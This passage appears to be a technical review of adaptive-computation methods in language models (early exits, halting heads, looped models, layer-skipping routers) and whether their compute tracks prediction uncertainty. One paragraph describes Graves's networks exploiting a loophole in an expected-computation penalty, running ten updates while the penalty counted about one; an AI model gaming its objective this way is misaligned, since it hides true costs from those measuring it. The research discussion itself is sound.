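To approximate the ideal rule, Kubaty and colleagues trained a small network at each exit to predict whether stopping there was right, using the five highest probabilities at that exit and their values at earlier exits. On an image-recognition test, with a quarter of the full compute, the original network scored 71.4%, the calibrated one 71.9% and the one with the new stopping rule 73.3%. The small networks' scores were much worse calibrated than those from standard calibration, with an average error of 0.15 against 0.02. In a separate test, a network deliberately made overconfident also beat its calibrated version. These experiments all used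 images, which have one label each and probably little irreducible uncertainty. Open-ended text has many more positions where extra layers can't help, so the problem could well be larger there.

### Predicting difficulty in advance

A model could skip the repeated confidence checks if it could predict how many layers a token needs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Hash-Based Early Exiting Approach For Language Understanding and Generation*, tested whether a network can learn to do this. They added an exit to every layer of BERT, an older model that labels text instead of generating it, and recorded which exits labelled each word correctly in a name-finding task. They then trained several networks to predict these results. Overall, the networks were barely more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. The best one identified only 45% of the cases in which an exit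 was wrong.

Ahdritz and colleagues had more success with a classifier that read hidden states, but their task was easier. Sun and colleagues also had only 10,000 training examples. The result from Sun and colleagues is a reason to doubt learned difficulty estimates, including those of routers that skip individual layers, but it doesn't show that the hidden state lacks information about difficulty.

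Sun and colleagues then dropped prediction altogether and gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed exit layer, the same in training and in use. They compared several ways of assigning the layers in a six-layer model, including a random one. These are the scores on three classification tasks, with savings relative to the 12-layer BERT:

| How words get their exit layer | Saving in operations | Sentiment | Inference | Paraphrase |
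|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.0× | 85.7 | 90.1 | 86.3 |
| By similarity of meaning | 3.0× | 85.7 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| By frequency, common words first | 4.9× | 85.5 | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| At random, but redrawn after training | 3.0× | 85.5 | 89.7 | 85.0 |

Exit layers assigned at random did as well as those assigned by meaning, provided that the model had trained with them. A model can therefore adapt to an arbitrary distribution of compute, so good results from an adaptive model don't show that it gives more compute to harder tokens. The frequency rule saved the most compute. It would probably also make compute correlate with uncertainty, because rare words tend to be harder to predict, even though the rule doesn't measure uncertainty.

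### Extra work where entropy is high

Other methods start from a standard prediction and spend extra compute when its entropy is high. Compute again follows uncertainty by design, so the informative test is whether the extra compute helps more at high-entropy tokens than the same amount would if it were spent on random tokens or spread evenly over all tokens.

In *Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion*, Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) rerun the top layers of an existing model, without further training, on roughly the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy. They mix a little of the final hidden state into the state that first entered those layers, run the layers again, and repeat until the prediction settles, up to three times. They tested eight models on six sets of maths problems, rerunning between one and ten layers.

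The extra layers did not improve single answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy averaged over the eight models and ten settings was 0.25 percentage points lower than without them. The gains came from taking a majority vote over all ten settings, which raised one 3-billion-parameter model from 64.6% to 69.2%. But a vote over ten ordinary random samples from the same model reached 72.6% without rerunning any layers. Combining the two methods gave 74.2%, also with ten answers, so the reruns may add useful diversity.

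Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not report a run with the same number of randomly chosen tokens, so their results can't show whether entropy was a good way to choose tokens. Single answers could also have failed to improve because these models never learned to use their top layers more than once, and repeating those layers may not help on any token.

Switching to a larger model is a more dependable way to add useful computation. *Entropy Adaptive Decoding* (Simonds, 2025) averages the entropy over the last five tokens and uses the large model while that average is above a threshold. Each model writes at least ten tokens before a switch. Simonds tested pairs of models on 1,000 maths problems.

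If Simonds had sent whole problems to the large model at random, the expected score would lie on a straight line between the two models' own scores. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 30.4% and 46.4% alone, so random allocation with 45% of the work going to the large model would be expected to score 37.6%. Entropy switching scored 45.2% at the same share. For the 3- and 11-billion pair, switching scored 50.4% against an expected 49.7%, a difference well within the noise for 1,000 problems. The advantage was larger for a pair of Qwen models, 69.0% against an expected 50.5%, but that baseline is less certain because Simonds gives the same score for two different small Qwen models.

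Entropy switching thus clearly beat random allocation of whole problems in one Llama pair. A stricter control would switch at random points within each answer, because the large model may help the small one recover from errors wherever it takes over, and this alone could lift the score above the straight line.

*EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2025) splits an answer in two when entropy rises above a threshold. One version continues with the most likely token and the other with the second most likely, up to 32 versions per problem. Problems that reach this limit then receive some of the compute left over from the others. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, Qwen3-4B found at least one correct answer for 80%, the same as with 32 independent samples, while generating 0.9 million tokens instead of 1.7 million. On another competition, HMMT 2025, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 50%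 to 57%, but an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's fell from 57% to 47%. A further version of the method did better, but it used the correct answers to decide which problems got more attempts.

Some of the saving is unrelated to uncertainty, because versions that share a beginning generate it only once, wherever they split. Entropy does carry some information about whole problems. Across the sequences that Qwen3-4B generated, higher entropy peaks correlated with fewer correct answers (−0.55). That supports giving more attempts to problems with high peaks, but testing whether the peaks are also the best places to split would require a comparison with the same number of splits at random positions.

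## Looped models that learn when to stop

A looped model with a halting head learns when to stop instead of using a confidence threshold, so any relation between its compute and its uncertainty comes from training. The usual training losses favour extra loops where they still lower the loss, which is where uncertainty is reducible. But the number of loops a token runs depends heavily on the exit rule, so a loop count is hard to interpret without the rule.

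### Adaptive Computation Time

The idea is older than transformers. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to recurrent networks, which read their input one element at a time and carry a state forward. His method, ACT, lets the network update that state several times before reading the next element. After each update, a halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves on once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. The output for each element is an average of the outputs from all its updates, weighted by their halting numbers, except that the last update's weight is the remainder R needed to bring the total to 1.

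If the halting numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the total passes 0.99 at the third update, and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The ponder cost is the number of updates plus the remainder, or 3.2. Training minimises

prediction loss + τ × total ponder cost

where τ is the price of computation. The number of updates changes in jumps, so training can only push on R. Shrinking R means raising the earlier halting numbers, until eventually the network needs one update fewer. The results depended strongly on τ, and Graves had no principled way to choose it.

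Graves also tried penalising the expected number of updates, and the networks found a loophole. Suppose a network gives itself a 98% chance of stopping at the first update, no chance at the next eight, and certainty at the tenth. The expected number is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, but the network computes all ten. To make the tenth update count despite its 2% weight, it only has to make that update's output very large. (The figures are invented, but Graves describes this trick.)

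On addition problems, the number of updates grew roughly in line with the number of digits. The benefit was less clear on ordinary text. Graves trained networks to predict Wikipedia one character at a time, markup included, and ACT barely changed their error. The networks used far fewer extra updates than on the synthetic tasks. They used more updates at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. The number of updates did not increase on two ID numbers in the markup, where both entropy and loss were high.

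This pattern matches entropy in some places but not in others. After a space, the first letter of the next word is hard to guess, so compute and entropy are both high. After a comma, the next character is almost always a space, so entropy is low, but compute is still high. In the ID numbers, entropy is high but compute is low. Graves suggests that the work done at a comma helps to predict the coming word or clause, while no amount of work helps to predict random digits. An ideal allocator would do the same if it valued each update for its effect on later predictions as well as the next one. However, the comparison of compute with entropy and loss rests on plots of two short passages from one network, with no correlation coefficient.

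### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced ACT's running average with true stopping probabilities. After step n, the halting head gives λₙ, the chance of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The overall chance of stopping at step n is

pₙ = λₙ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁)

With λ values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average is 2.4 steps. When the trained model runs, it makes a random draw after each step to decide whether to stop. The training loss is

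Σ pₙ Lₙ + β·D(p‖g)

where Lₙ is the loss of the prediction made at step n. The second term pulls the stopping probabilities towards a fixed prior g, under which each step is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. ACT averages the predictions and scores the average. PonderNet scores each prediction and averages the scores, so every step at which the model might stop has to produce a usable prediction.

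A short calculation shows what this loss rewards. If the losses Lₙ are held fixed, the best stopping probabilities are

pₙ ∝ gₙ exp(−Lₙ / β)

Adding the same amount to every Lₙ leaves them unchanged, so the irreducible part of the expected loss cancels, as it did for the ideal allocator. A coin flip and an already settled word ending would both get the prior g.

In real training, the losses change. Steps with a higher stopping probability get more weight in the loss, so they improve faster and gain even more probability. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) gives this feedback as a possible reason why, on binary addition, a PonderNet-style model was less accurate on unfamiliar inputs and varied more between runs than the paper's own method.

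PonderNet did well on a parity task, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. It settled at about three steps even when the prior favoured ten, and used about five on strings longer than any it had trained on. Banino and colleagues recommended making one stopping decision for the whole input, but looped language models have mostly gone back to deciding separately for each token.

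### Ouro's two training stages

Ouro, the looped model from Zhu and colleagues, has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and runs up to four loops. Its exit gate is a halting head that gives PonderNet-style probabilities. In the first stage, the gate and the language model train together on

Σ pₜ ℓₜ − β H(p)

where ℓₜ is the token's loss after loop t and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, not of the next-token prediction. Without the entropy term, the deepest loop would attract all the probability, because it usually has the lowest loss and would then get most of the training. Apart from a constant, this is PonderNet's loss with a prior that favours no loop over any other.

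The same calculation as before shows how such a gate should behave at β = 0.05, the value used for most of Ouro's training. On a coin flip, the gate would be equally likely to stop after any of the four loops, so it would run 2.5 on average. If each loop lowered the loss by 0.05 nats, stopping after each loop would be about 2.7 times as likely as stopping after the one before, and the average would rise to 3.5. The gate would therefore run more loops when uncertainty is reducible, but it would still run extra loops on tokens that gain nothing from them.

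In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. For each token they measure I, the amount by which the latest loop lowered the loss on the actual next token, counting any increase as zero. The gate learns to continue with probability

w = σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.1 nats gives a target of 0.99, and 0.05 nats gives 0.90.

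The second stage should track reducible uncertainty more closely than the first, because it compares the actual gain from a loop with a threshold. But its target probability of continuing is still 0.44 when a loop brings no improvement, which weakens the link. A gate that gave this value after every loop would reach cumulative exit probabilities of 0.56, 0.81 and 0.92 after one, two and three loops. When predicting a coin flip, which extra loops can't improve, the model would therefore stop after one loop if it exited at a cumulative probability of 50%, and after three if it exited at 90%.

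Counting loss increases as zero also lets irreducible uncertainty affect the gate again. Suppose the prediction for a fair coin drifts from 50% heads to 55%. If heads comes up, the loss falls by 0.095 nats and the target is 0.99. If tails comes up, the loss rises, the improvement counts as zero and the target is 0.44. The gate's output can't depend on which side will come up, so it learns the average, 0.71, and tends to continue even though the expected loss has gone up slightly. The first stage avoids this problem because it uses both increases and decreases. How much the problem matters for Ouro depends on how far the model's predictions drift on open-ended text.

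An exit decision also saves compute only if the software stops looping at that point. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, found that Ouro's released code runs all four loops on every token and then selects which loop's prediction to use. A log of those exit steps would show which loop's prediction was used for each token, but the compute per token would be constant.

Actually skipping loops can damage the model. In *CHASE*, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) added Ouro's gate to a looped version of Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. When a token skipped its deeper loops, it didn't update the state that later tokens needed in those loops, and predictions became much worse. After further training in which loops were actually skipped, the model ran about half of them, and its perplexity (the exponential of the average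 loss) stayed within a few percent of the full model's.

### Predicted, realized and batched steps

Wu and colleagues at Apple made the most careful measurements of halting heads, using looped models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the model described earlier, which ran about twice as many iterations as its head predicted, with what they call the mixture loss. This loss takes an average of the hidden states from all eight iterations, weighted by the stopping probabilities, and scores the single prediction made from that average. They compared it with PonderNet's per-step loss, which scores each iteration's prediction separately.

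In use, a token stops when its stopping probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. The figures below use a threshold of 90% for the mixture loss and 30% for the per-step loss:

| Training loss | Parameters | Steps the head predicts | Steps a token runs | Steps a batch of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 140M | 3.81 | 7.86 | – |
| Mixture | 370M | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 |
| Mixture | 770M | 3.63 | 7.67 | – |
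| Mixture | 1.3B | 3.61 | 7.61 | – |
| Per-step | 140M | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 |
| Per-step | 370M | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
| Per-step | 770M | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 |

The prediction is an average, while the exit rule acts on a percentile, and the two can be far apart. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a token that has a 33% chance of stopping at the first iteration, 15% at the second and 18% at the eighth. With plausible values for the iterations in between, its probabilities are:

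| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Running total | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The average is 3.7 iterations, but the running total is only 0.82 after the seventh, so the token runs all eight under a 90% threshold. With the same model and probabilities, an 80% threshold would stop it at the seventh iteration, a 50% threshold at the third and a 30% threshold at the first.

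Predicted and realized steps can even rank two tokens in opposite orders. A token certain to stop at iteration 5 has a higher predicted average than the token in the table (5 against 3.7), but under the 90% threshold it runs for 5 iterations while the token in the table runs for 8. The two measures could therefore correlate quite differently with entropy, even in the same model on the same text.

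Servers usually generate text for many users at once, and each pass continues until the last token in the batch has stopped. In the per-step model with 370 million parameters, the average token stopped after 2.83 iterations, but a pass over 32 sequences ran 4.40. This made the model 1.6 times as fast as running all eight iterations, whereas it would have been 2.3 times as fast if every token had run the average number. At a threshold that preserved the quality of Ouro-2.6B, individual tokens skipped about 10% of their iterations, and batches of 32 tokens skipped about 1%. The number of iterations a batch runs is also useless as a signal about any one token, because it depends on the other tokens in the batch.

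"Compute" can therefore mean predicted, realized or batched steps, and anyone who claims that it tracks uncertainty has to specify which. Realized steps are the natural choice for studying single tokens, but researchers need to report the exit threshold with them.

Wu and colleagues traced the mismatch to the mixture loss by replacing the blend with the final iteration's state alone. This raised the loss of the models trained with the mixture loss by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte of text, most of the gap between their smallest and largest models, but did not raise the loss of the per-step models. Scoring every iteration was not enough by itself to make tokens stop early. With a weak pull towards the prior (β = 0.01), tokens still averaged more than six iterations, even at a 5% threshold. The average fell to about three only when the pull was ten times as strong.

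### Do the right tokens get the extra loops?

Wu and colleagues also compared their method with random allocation, a test that many of the entropy-based methods lacked. They took the iteration counts that the exit rule had chosen in the 140-million-parameter per-step model and reassigned them to tokens at random. This kept total compute the same but raised the loss from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte. The head was therefore, at least to some extent, giving extra iterations to tokens that benefited from them.

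The effect of allocation is small and accounts for about two-fifths of the model's lead over a looped model that had no halting head and ran the same number of iterations. The rest came mostly from training that improved predictions made after few iterations. When Wu and colleagues also trained the model without a halting head to predict well after few iterations, the lead shrank to about a third of its size, and most of what remained was due to allocation. The shuffling test shows that allocation helps, but it doesn't show whether the head responds to uncertainty, the kind of token or something else in the hidden state.

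Other looped models learn when to stop in different ways. Think-at-Hard has a component that determines for each token whether to iterate, and Mixture-of-Recursions uses routers to assign each token a recursion depth. AdaPonderLM puts a gate after each iteration. Wu and colleagues report that it runs about 10% fewer iterations at comparable perplexity.

### Learned gates and confidence rules

A halting head determines when a looped model stops and, during training, how much each loop contributes to the loss. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tried to separate these two effects. They distinguish the trajectory (the sequence of hidden states that the loops produce) from the stopping rule applied to it.

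Their main experiments used modular arithmetic. Small looped models, with up to six loops, had to give the result of an expression with up to ten operations, all modulo 23. Some models trained with a learned gate. Others gave each loop a fixed weight in the loss, with more weight on the early loops, and never learned when to stop. For these, Popescu and colleagues added a simple rule after training, such as stopping when the entropy is low enough or when the gap between the top two scores is large enough. The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach each level of accuracy:

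| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed loop weights | Gap between top two scores | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Fixed loop weights | Same depth for all expressions | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Linear gate | The gate itself | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Two-layer gate | The gate itself | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

An entropy threshold matched the score gap to within 0.01 loops. To find out whether the gates or the trajectories were at fault, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. On a model trained with fixed weights, the new gates reached nearly full accuracy with far fewer loops. On a model trained with a gate, they did no better than the original gate. The gates could learn a good stopping rule, but training the model jointly with a gate had made its intermediate predictions worse.

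Entropy works well on this task, as one would expect when each expression has exactly one correct result and the model sees everything it needs to work it out. All of the model's uncertainty is therefore reducible. Entropy falls as the calculation nears completion, and the model stays uncertain about harder expressions for more loops. But ordinary text also contains tokens like the coin flip, on which an entropy rule would use every loop without any benefit.

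Popescu and colleagues then tested the released Ouro models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared the gate with the best simple rule on each, choosing rules and thresholds on validation data. Each cell gives accuracy and average loops:

| Benchmark | 1.4B, gate | 1.4B, simple rule | 2.6B, gate | 2.6B, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.6%, 3.75 | 67.3%, 3.86 | 74.4%, 3.33 | 74.7%, 3.30 |
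| ARC-Easy | 82.9%, 2.72 | 83.2%, 2.69 | 87.2%, 3.68 | 87.2%, 3.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.8%, 2.65 | 59.5%, 3.12 | 66.6%, 3.38 | 65.8%, 2.90 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.8%, 3.13 | 41.6%, 2.95 | 43.4%, 3.78 | 41.6%, 2.63 |
| HellaSwag | 72.8%, 3.94 | 72.9%, 3.13 | 77.5%, 2.93 | 77.6%, 3.69 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.7%, 3.43 | 74.9%, 3.93 | 81.1%, 2.49 | 80.5%, 2.37 |

The simple rule and the gate performed about equally well. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, the gate in six, and they tied in one. The simple rule used fewer loops in seven. Most of the accuracy differences are under one percentage point and come from single runs. Earlier, Zhu and colleagues found the gate best at every compute budget on MMLU, though a rule based on changes in the hidden state was only one or two points behind.

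Among the simple stopping rules, entropy was best in one of the 12 cases and another confidence measure in three. In the other eight, the best rule stopped when the hidden state had nearly stopped changing, which measures whether the computation has settled rather than how uncertain the prediction is. We can't tell from these results whether uncertain tokens get more loops, because the loop counts are averaged over each benchmark. We also can't use the averages to rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because each benchmark has its own threshold. On HellaSwag, the gate averaged 3.94 loops in the smaller model and 2.93 in the larger one.

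### How the threshold decides the winner

Pagadala tested how much such comparisons depend on how researchers choose the threshold. He froze Ouro-1.4B and used each method to make one stopping decision per question. The methods were Ouro's gate, a small probe trained to predict whether the answer would still change, and an untrained rule that stopped when the divergence between successive loops was small. He set the thresholds on development data with two procedures. The lenient one allowed an estimated accuracy loss of up to one percentage point, while the strict one also required the upper end of a confidence interval for that loss to stay within one point.

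On three benchmarks with 4,750 test questions, the probe saved 23.9% of the loops under the strict procedure, compared with 18.6% for the gate. Under the lenient procedure, the gate saved 35.9% and the probe 33.7%. Neither comparison holds accuracy equal, and most of the lenient thresholds lost more than one point of accuracy on the test questions. Under the strict procedure, the probe was not shown to be better than the untrained divergence rule. On Social IQa, which was not used in development, the probe stopped too early and lost 3.26 points of accuracy, while the gate stayed within its limit.

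On OpenBookQA, the lenient procedure set the gate's stopping threshold at a cumulative exit probability of 0.000019. The gate's output was still usable for ranking questions, but it could not be read as the probability that further computation was unnecessary.

A loop count may also include loops run after the model has settled on a token. Pagadala cites a 2026 study of eight looped models by Olszowiec and colleagues. Most of the models reached their final top choice in the first iteration for the large majority of generated tokens, and Ouro's gate fired several iterations after the choice was fixed. The later loops can still improve the probabilities.

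Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain how an answer can be settled while its scores keep moving. Suppose answers A, B and C have scores of 5, 3 and 0, and later loops bring them to 7, 4 and 3.5. C gains the most but started too far behind to catch up. A's lead over B, its nearest rival, grows from 2 to 3, yet a stopping rule based only on the size of the score changes would keep the model looping.

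Luo and Yu measured this in Ouro-1.4B and Huginn-3.5B, a looped model they ran for 32 steps. They started from a test that already ignored changes shared by all the answers. When they also accounted for which answers moved and how far behind each one was, the earliest safe stopping point came sooner by a further 22 to 34% of the total depth. They used only 32 questions from each of two benchmarks. Their test also needs the final scores, so a running model couldn't use it to decide when to stop.

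## Routers that skip layers

A layer-skipping router decides at each layer whether to run that layer for a token, whereas a halting head only decides when to stop processing the token. None of the routers described here receives the model's entropy or confidence as an input. Zheng, Xie and colleagues nevertheless found in *AVERT* (2026) that tokens with high entropy tend to get more layers. The rule that sets the compute budget determines how much the number of layers can vary between tokens, and some rules give every token the same number.

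### Mixture-of-Depths

Many later routers build on the design that Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Depths*, introduced. At a routed layer, the router multiplies each token's hidden state x by a learned vector w to get a single score, r = w·x. The layer has a fixed capacity of k tokens per sequence, and only the k tokens with the highest scores go through it. (This is expert-choice routing, in which the layer picks the tokens.) For these tokens the output is

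x + r·f(x)

where f stands for the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. The other tokens pass by unchanged. Because the score multiplies the layer's output, ordinary training on next-token prediction also trains the router.

The best version had a router at every second layer, and each router let through 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a sequence (12.5%). A model that chose tokens at random did much worse than a standard transformer, so it matters which tokens get through.

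With a fixed capacity, each routed layer processes the same share of tokens in every sequence. If that share is 12.5%, a 24-layer model with 12 routed layers could run anywhere from 12 to 24 layers on a given token, but the average would always be 12 + 12 × 0.125 = 13.5. A page of dense mathematics would therefore get the same total as a shopping list of equal length. The layer counts could show which tokens the router ranked highest within a text, but not whether the text as a whole was hard.

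Selecting the top k also requires scores for later tokens, which don't exist yet when the model is generating text. Raposo and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict whether each token would be in the top k, which it did with up to 99% accuracy.

"Mixture-of-Depths" says only that "preliminary analyses" suggest that tokens that go through more of the routed layers tend to have higher-entropy predictions. It gives no coefficient, plot or description of the test, so the result is tentative. The paper also explains why the correlation should be imperfect. Later tokens can't attend to a token at a layer it skipped, so a token may go through a layer because later predictions need it, even if its own next token is obvious. Graves suggested something similar about the extra updates his network ran at commas.

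Part of speech could also produce a correlation between compute and entropy, because some parts of speech are followed by more predictable words than others. *What Do Mixture-of-Depth Routers Learn?* describes routers trained on Gemma 2 2B, where a token's part of speech correlated with whether it skipped a layer. The routers often treated the same part of speech differently at different layers.

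### Choosing which tokens loop again

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim et al., 2025) applies the same kind of selection to looped models. Every token goes through the first loop. A router then selects the tokens that continue, and a token that drops out can't return. With a maximum of three loops, two-thirds of tokens run the second and one-third run the third, so the average is always two loops per token. In another version, a router assigns each token its number of loops at the start. At equal training compute, this version averaged 40.0% on a set of benchmarks, against 42.6% for loop-by-loop selection.

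The evidence on which tokens go through more loops comes from a single passage of text. "People", "Drugs" and "-ensively confident" went through three loops, while "and", dashes and line breaks went through two. Words of moderate importance usually went through one. Bae and colleagues conclude that the number of loops closely follows a token's semantic importance, but this doesn't explain why function words and punctuation got more loops than moderately important words.

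Uncertainty about the next token might better explain how many loops each token runs. A token's loops help predict the token after it, and many different words can follow "and" or a line break. But Bae and colleagues did not measure entropy in this example, and one passage is not enough evidence to choose between the two explanations.

### FlexiDepth's layer counts

FlexiDepth avoids the fixed capacity that hides differences between tasks. In *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) built it by adding a router and a small adapter to each of the last 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers, leaving the original weights unchanged. A token goes through a layer if its router score passes a threshold, and through the adapter otherwise. The model still computes keys and values for a token that skips a layer, so later tokens can attend to it.

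They recorded the layers per token on 100 news paragraphs and 100 lists of numbers:

| Task | Average layers | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a paragraph | 21.95 | 6.05 |
| Summarise a paragraph | 28.65 | 18.31 |
| Continue a paragraph | 30.27 | 12.59 |
| Repeat a list | 20.09 | 8.08 |
| Add up a list | 22.45 | 14.67 |
| Multiply a list | 23.90 | 21.61 |

The model used the most layers on average when continuing a news story, more than when multiplying, even though a multiplication has a definite answer that the model often gets wrong. The difference between prose and numbers explains only part of this gap, since copying prose used 1.9 more layers than repeating numbers, while continuing prose used 6.4 more than multiplying. The averages look more like a response to open-endedness than to difficulty, but they depend heavily on how much of the output is copied. The multiplication average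 includes many tokens that the model copied from earlier lines, and the model consistently ran all its layers when it produced the products themselves.

Luo and colleagues say that tokens with high uncertainty need more layers, but they inferred the uncertainty from examples instead of measuring entropy. In a summary of a story about the footballer Bissouma, the model used few layers for "souma" after "Bis" and for "trophy" after "win a". These tokens were surely easy to predict, but both phrases also appear in the prompt, so the router may have been responding to copying rather than to uncertainty in general.

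The router's design also affects which tokens get the layers. When Luo and colleagues replaced their small two-stage network with a single linear layer, the router gave too few layers to tokens that required calculation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 65.7% to 13.1%. The amount of skipping also depends on the underlying model. With the same training settings, Llama-3-8B skipped an average of 6.25 layers across six benchmarks, while Qwen-2.5-3B skipped only 1.49, so Qwen's layer count had little room to vary.

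### How the budget rule limits variation

Suppose a 32-layer model has a budget of 50% of its layers, and two tokens in the same answer pass through 12 and 20 layers. Their average is 16, which meets the budget. Whether a model can learn to split its compute this way depends on how the budget is defined.

BUDDY makes it impossible. In this method, from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BUDDY*, every token runs the first layer, the last layer and the k middle layers with the highest router scores, where

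k = round(bL) − 2

for a budget b and a model with L layers. At 50%, each token runs 14 middle layers and 16 in total. The router can pick different layers as the text grows, and this seems to be useful: summaries were better when it chose again at every token than when it kept its choice from the prompt. But the number of layers is constant, so under a set budget it carries no information about uncertainty. BUDDY also has an optional component that chooses the budget from the context, in which case the number can vary.

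Other methods allow variation but penalise it. D-LLM, from 2024, penalises each token for deviating from a target depth. Zheng and colleagues tested a rule of this kind against their own, which penalises only the average for a whole request:

per-token loss = average of |aₜ − Ω|

request-average loss = |average of aₜ − Ω|

Here aₜ is the fraction of layers that token t runs, and Ω is the budget. The two tokens run 0.375 and 0.625 of the layers, so each is 0.125 away from the budget. The per-token loss is 0.125, while the request-average loss is zero because the deviations cancel.

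That difference is large in training because Zheng and colleagues multiply the budget loss by 10 before adding it to the next-token loss. Under the per-token rule, the pair's penalty would be 1.25, more than the average next-token loss of 1.08 in the last epoch of that run. Tokens therefore had little room to differ. In that epoch, they missed their targets by an average of 1.64% of the layers, or about half a layer. Roughly half of that is unavoidable, because the model can't run a fraction of a layer on a token.

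SkipGPT, from 2025, sets its compute target as an average over a whole training batch, so even entire answers can differ in how much of the model they use. One answer could use 60% of the model and another of equal length 100%, and together they would still meet a target of 80%.

FlexiDepth penalises the square of the number of layers each token uses, rather than setting a target. If two tokens differ by eight layers, their average penalty before weighting is 16 higher than if both used the same number of layers with the same total. At the penalty weight of 0.001 that Luo and colleagues used, this uneven split adds about 0.016 to the loss per token, if each router score is close to 0 or 1. The split would lower the total loss if it reduced the average next-token loss by more than that.

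| Method | What the budget rule controls | Can tokens in one answer differ? | Can averages differ between answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUDDY, at a set budget | Exact layers per token | No | No |
| Per-token penalty | Each token's distance from the target | Very little | Very little |
| AVERT | Average for each request | Yes | Very little, at a set budget |
| Mixture-of-Depths | Tokens per layer in a sequence | Yes | No, with top-k selection |
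| SkipGPT | Average over a training batch | Yes | Yes |
| FlexiDepth | Penalty on squared layers | Yes, at a small penalty | Yes |

A weak correlation between layers and entropy could come from the budget rule instead of the router. In AVERT, layer counts can carry information about tokens within an answer, but an answer's average layer count mostly reflects the budget the user chose.

Letting depth vary within a request also seems to improve the answers. Zheng and colleagues trained the same architecture under both rules and compared the two models at 13 budgets. Their average depths differed by at most 0.71 percentage points, but an automated judge rated the request-average model higher at 12 budgets and equal at the remaining one.

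### AVERT's entropy test

At each routed layer, AVERT's router takes as input the token's current hidden state and the request's budget, but not an entropy value or the number of layers run so far. It computes one score for running the layer and one for skipping it, then picks the option with the higher score. Every token runs through the first two layers, and the prompt and the first two generation steps run through every layer. A token that skips a layer goes through a small adapter instead and stores no keys or values at that layer.

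The number of layers used per token varies widely within an answer. In one response from LLaMA-3.1-8B at a 60% budget, the 125 routed tokens each passed through between 2 and 31 layers, with an average of 19.6.

To test whether this variation follows uncertainty, Zheng and colleagues:

1. Generated text with AVERT at a given budget and recorded the layers each token ran.
2. Replayed the same text through the same trained model with every layer switched on, and calculated the entropy of each next-token prediction.
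3. Paired the layers used to process each token with the entropy of the prediction made from it.
4. Divided the tokens into four equal groups by entropy and compared the average number of layers in each.

Zheng and colleagues found that groups of tokens with higher entropy ran more layers on average in the settings they plotted, which covered different models and budgets. Neither the router's inputs nor the training loss includes entropy, so the relation emerged from training. This is better evidence than FlexiDepth's examples or the remark in Mixture-of-Depths, because Zheng and colleagues measured entropy directly and compared tokens only within the same budget, so pooling different budgets can't explain the relation.

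Running the replay at full depth also removes a possible distortion. Skipping layers can raise a prediction's entropy by leaving the prediction unsettled, so measuring entropy on the shortened run could have hidden a positive relation between compute and entropy, or even reversed it.

The test does have limits. It did not control for position or kind of token, so the routers may have learned to recognise, for example, words that usually come before an open choice. Group averages can also rise steadily while individual tokens vary a great deal. If the four groups averaged 18, 19, 20 and 21 layers and tokens within each had a standard deviation of six layers, the correlation between group and depth would be only 0.18. (These figures are invented.)

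Full-depth entropy measures the uncertainty that remains after the model has run every layer, including the irreducible part. The result shows that AVERT runs more layers where the final prediction is uncertain, but it doesn't show that those layers reduce the uncertainty.

### What happens when a layer is skipped

A separate experiment came closer to measuring what each layer contributes. At every routed layer, Zheng and colleagues computed the hidden state both with the layer and with the adapter in its place. They passed each version through the output layer and found the rank of the token that the model eventually produced. Their measure of the difference was

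|log(rank if skipped + 1) − log(rank if run + 1)|

If the token ranked first with the layer and third without it, the difference would be |log 4 − log 2| = 0.69, while a move from 101st to 103rd would give only 0.02. In all three models and at both budgets tested, the differences were generally smaller for layers the router skipped than for those it ran. The routers therefore tended to skip layers that mattered less to the current prediction, much as an ideal allocator would.

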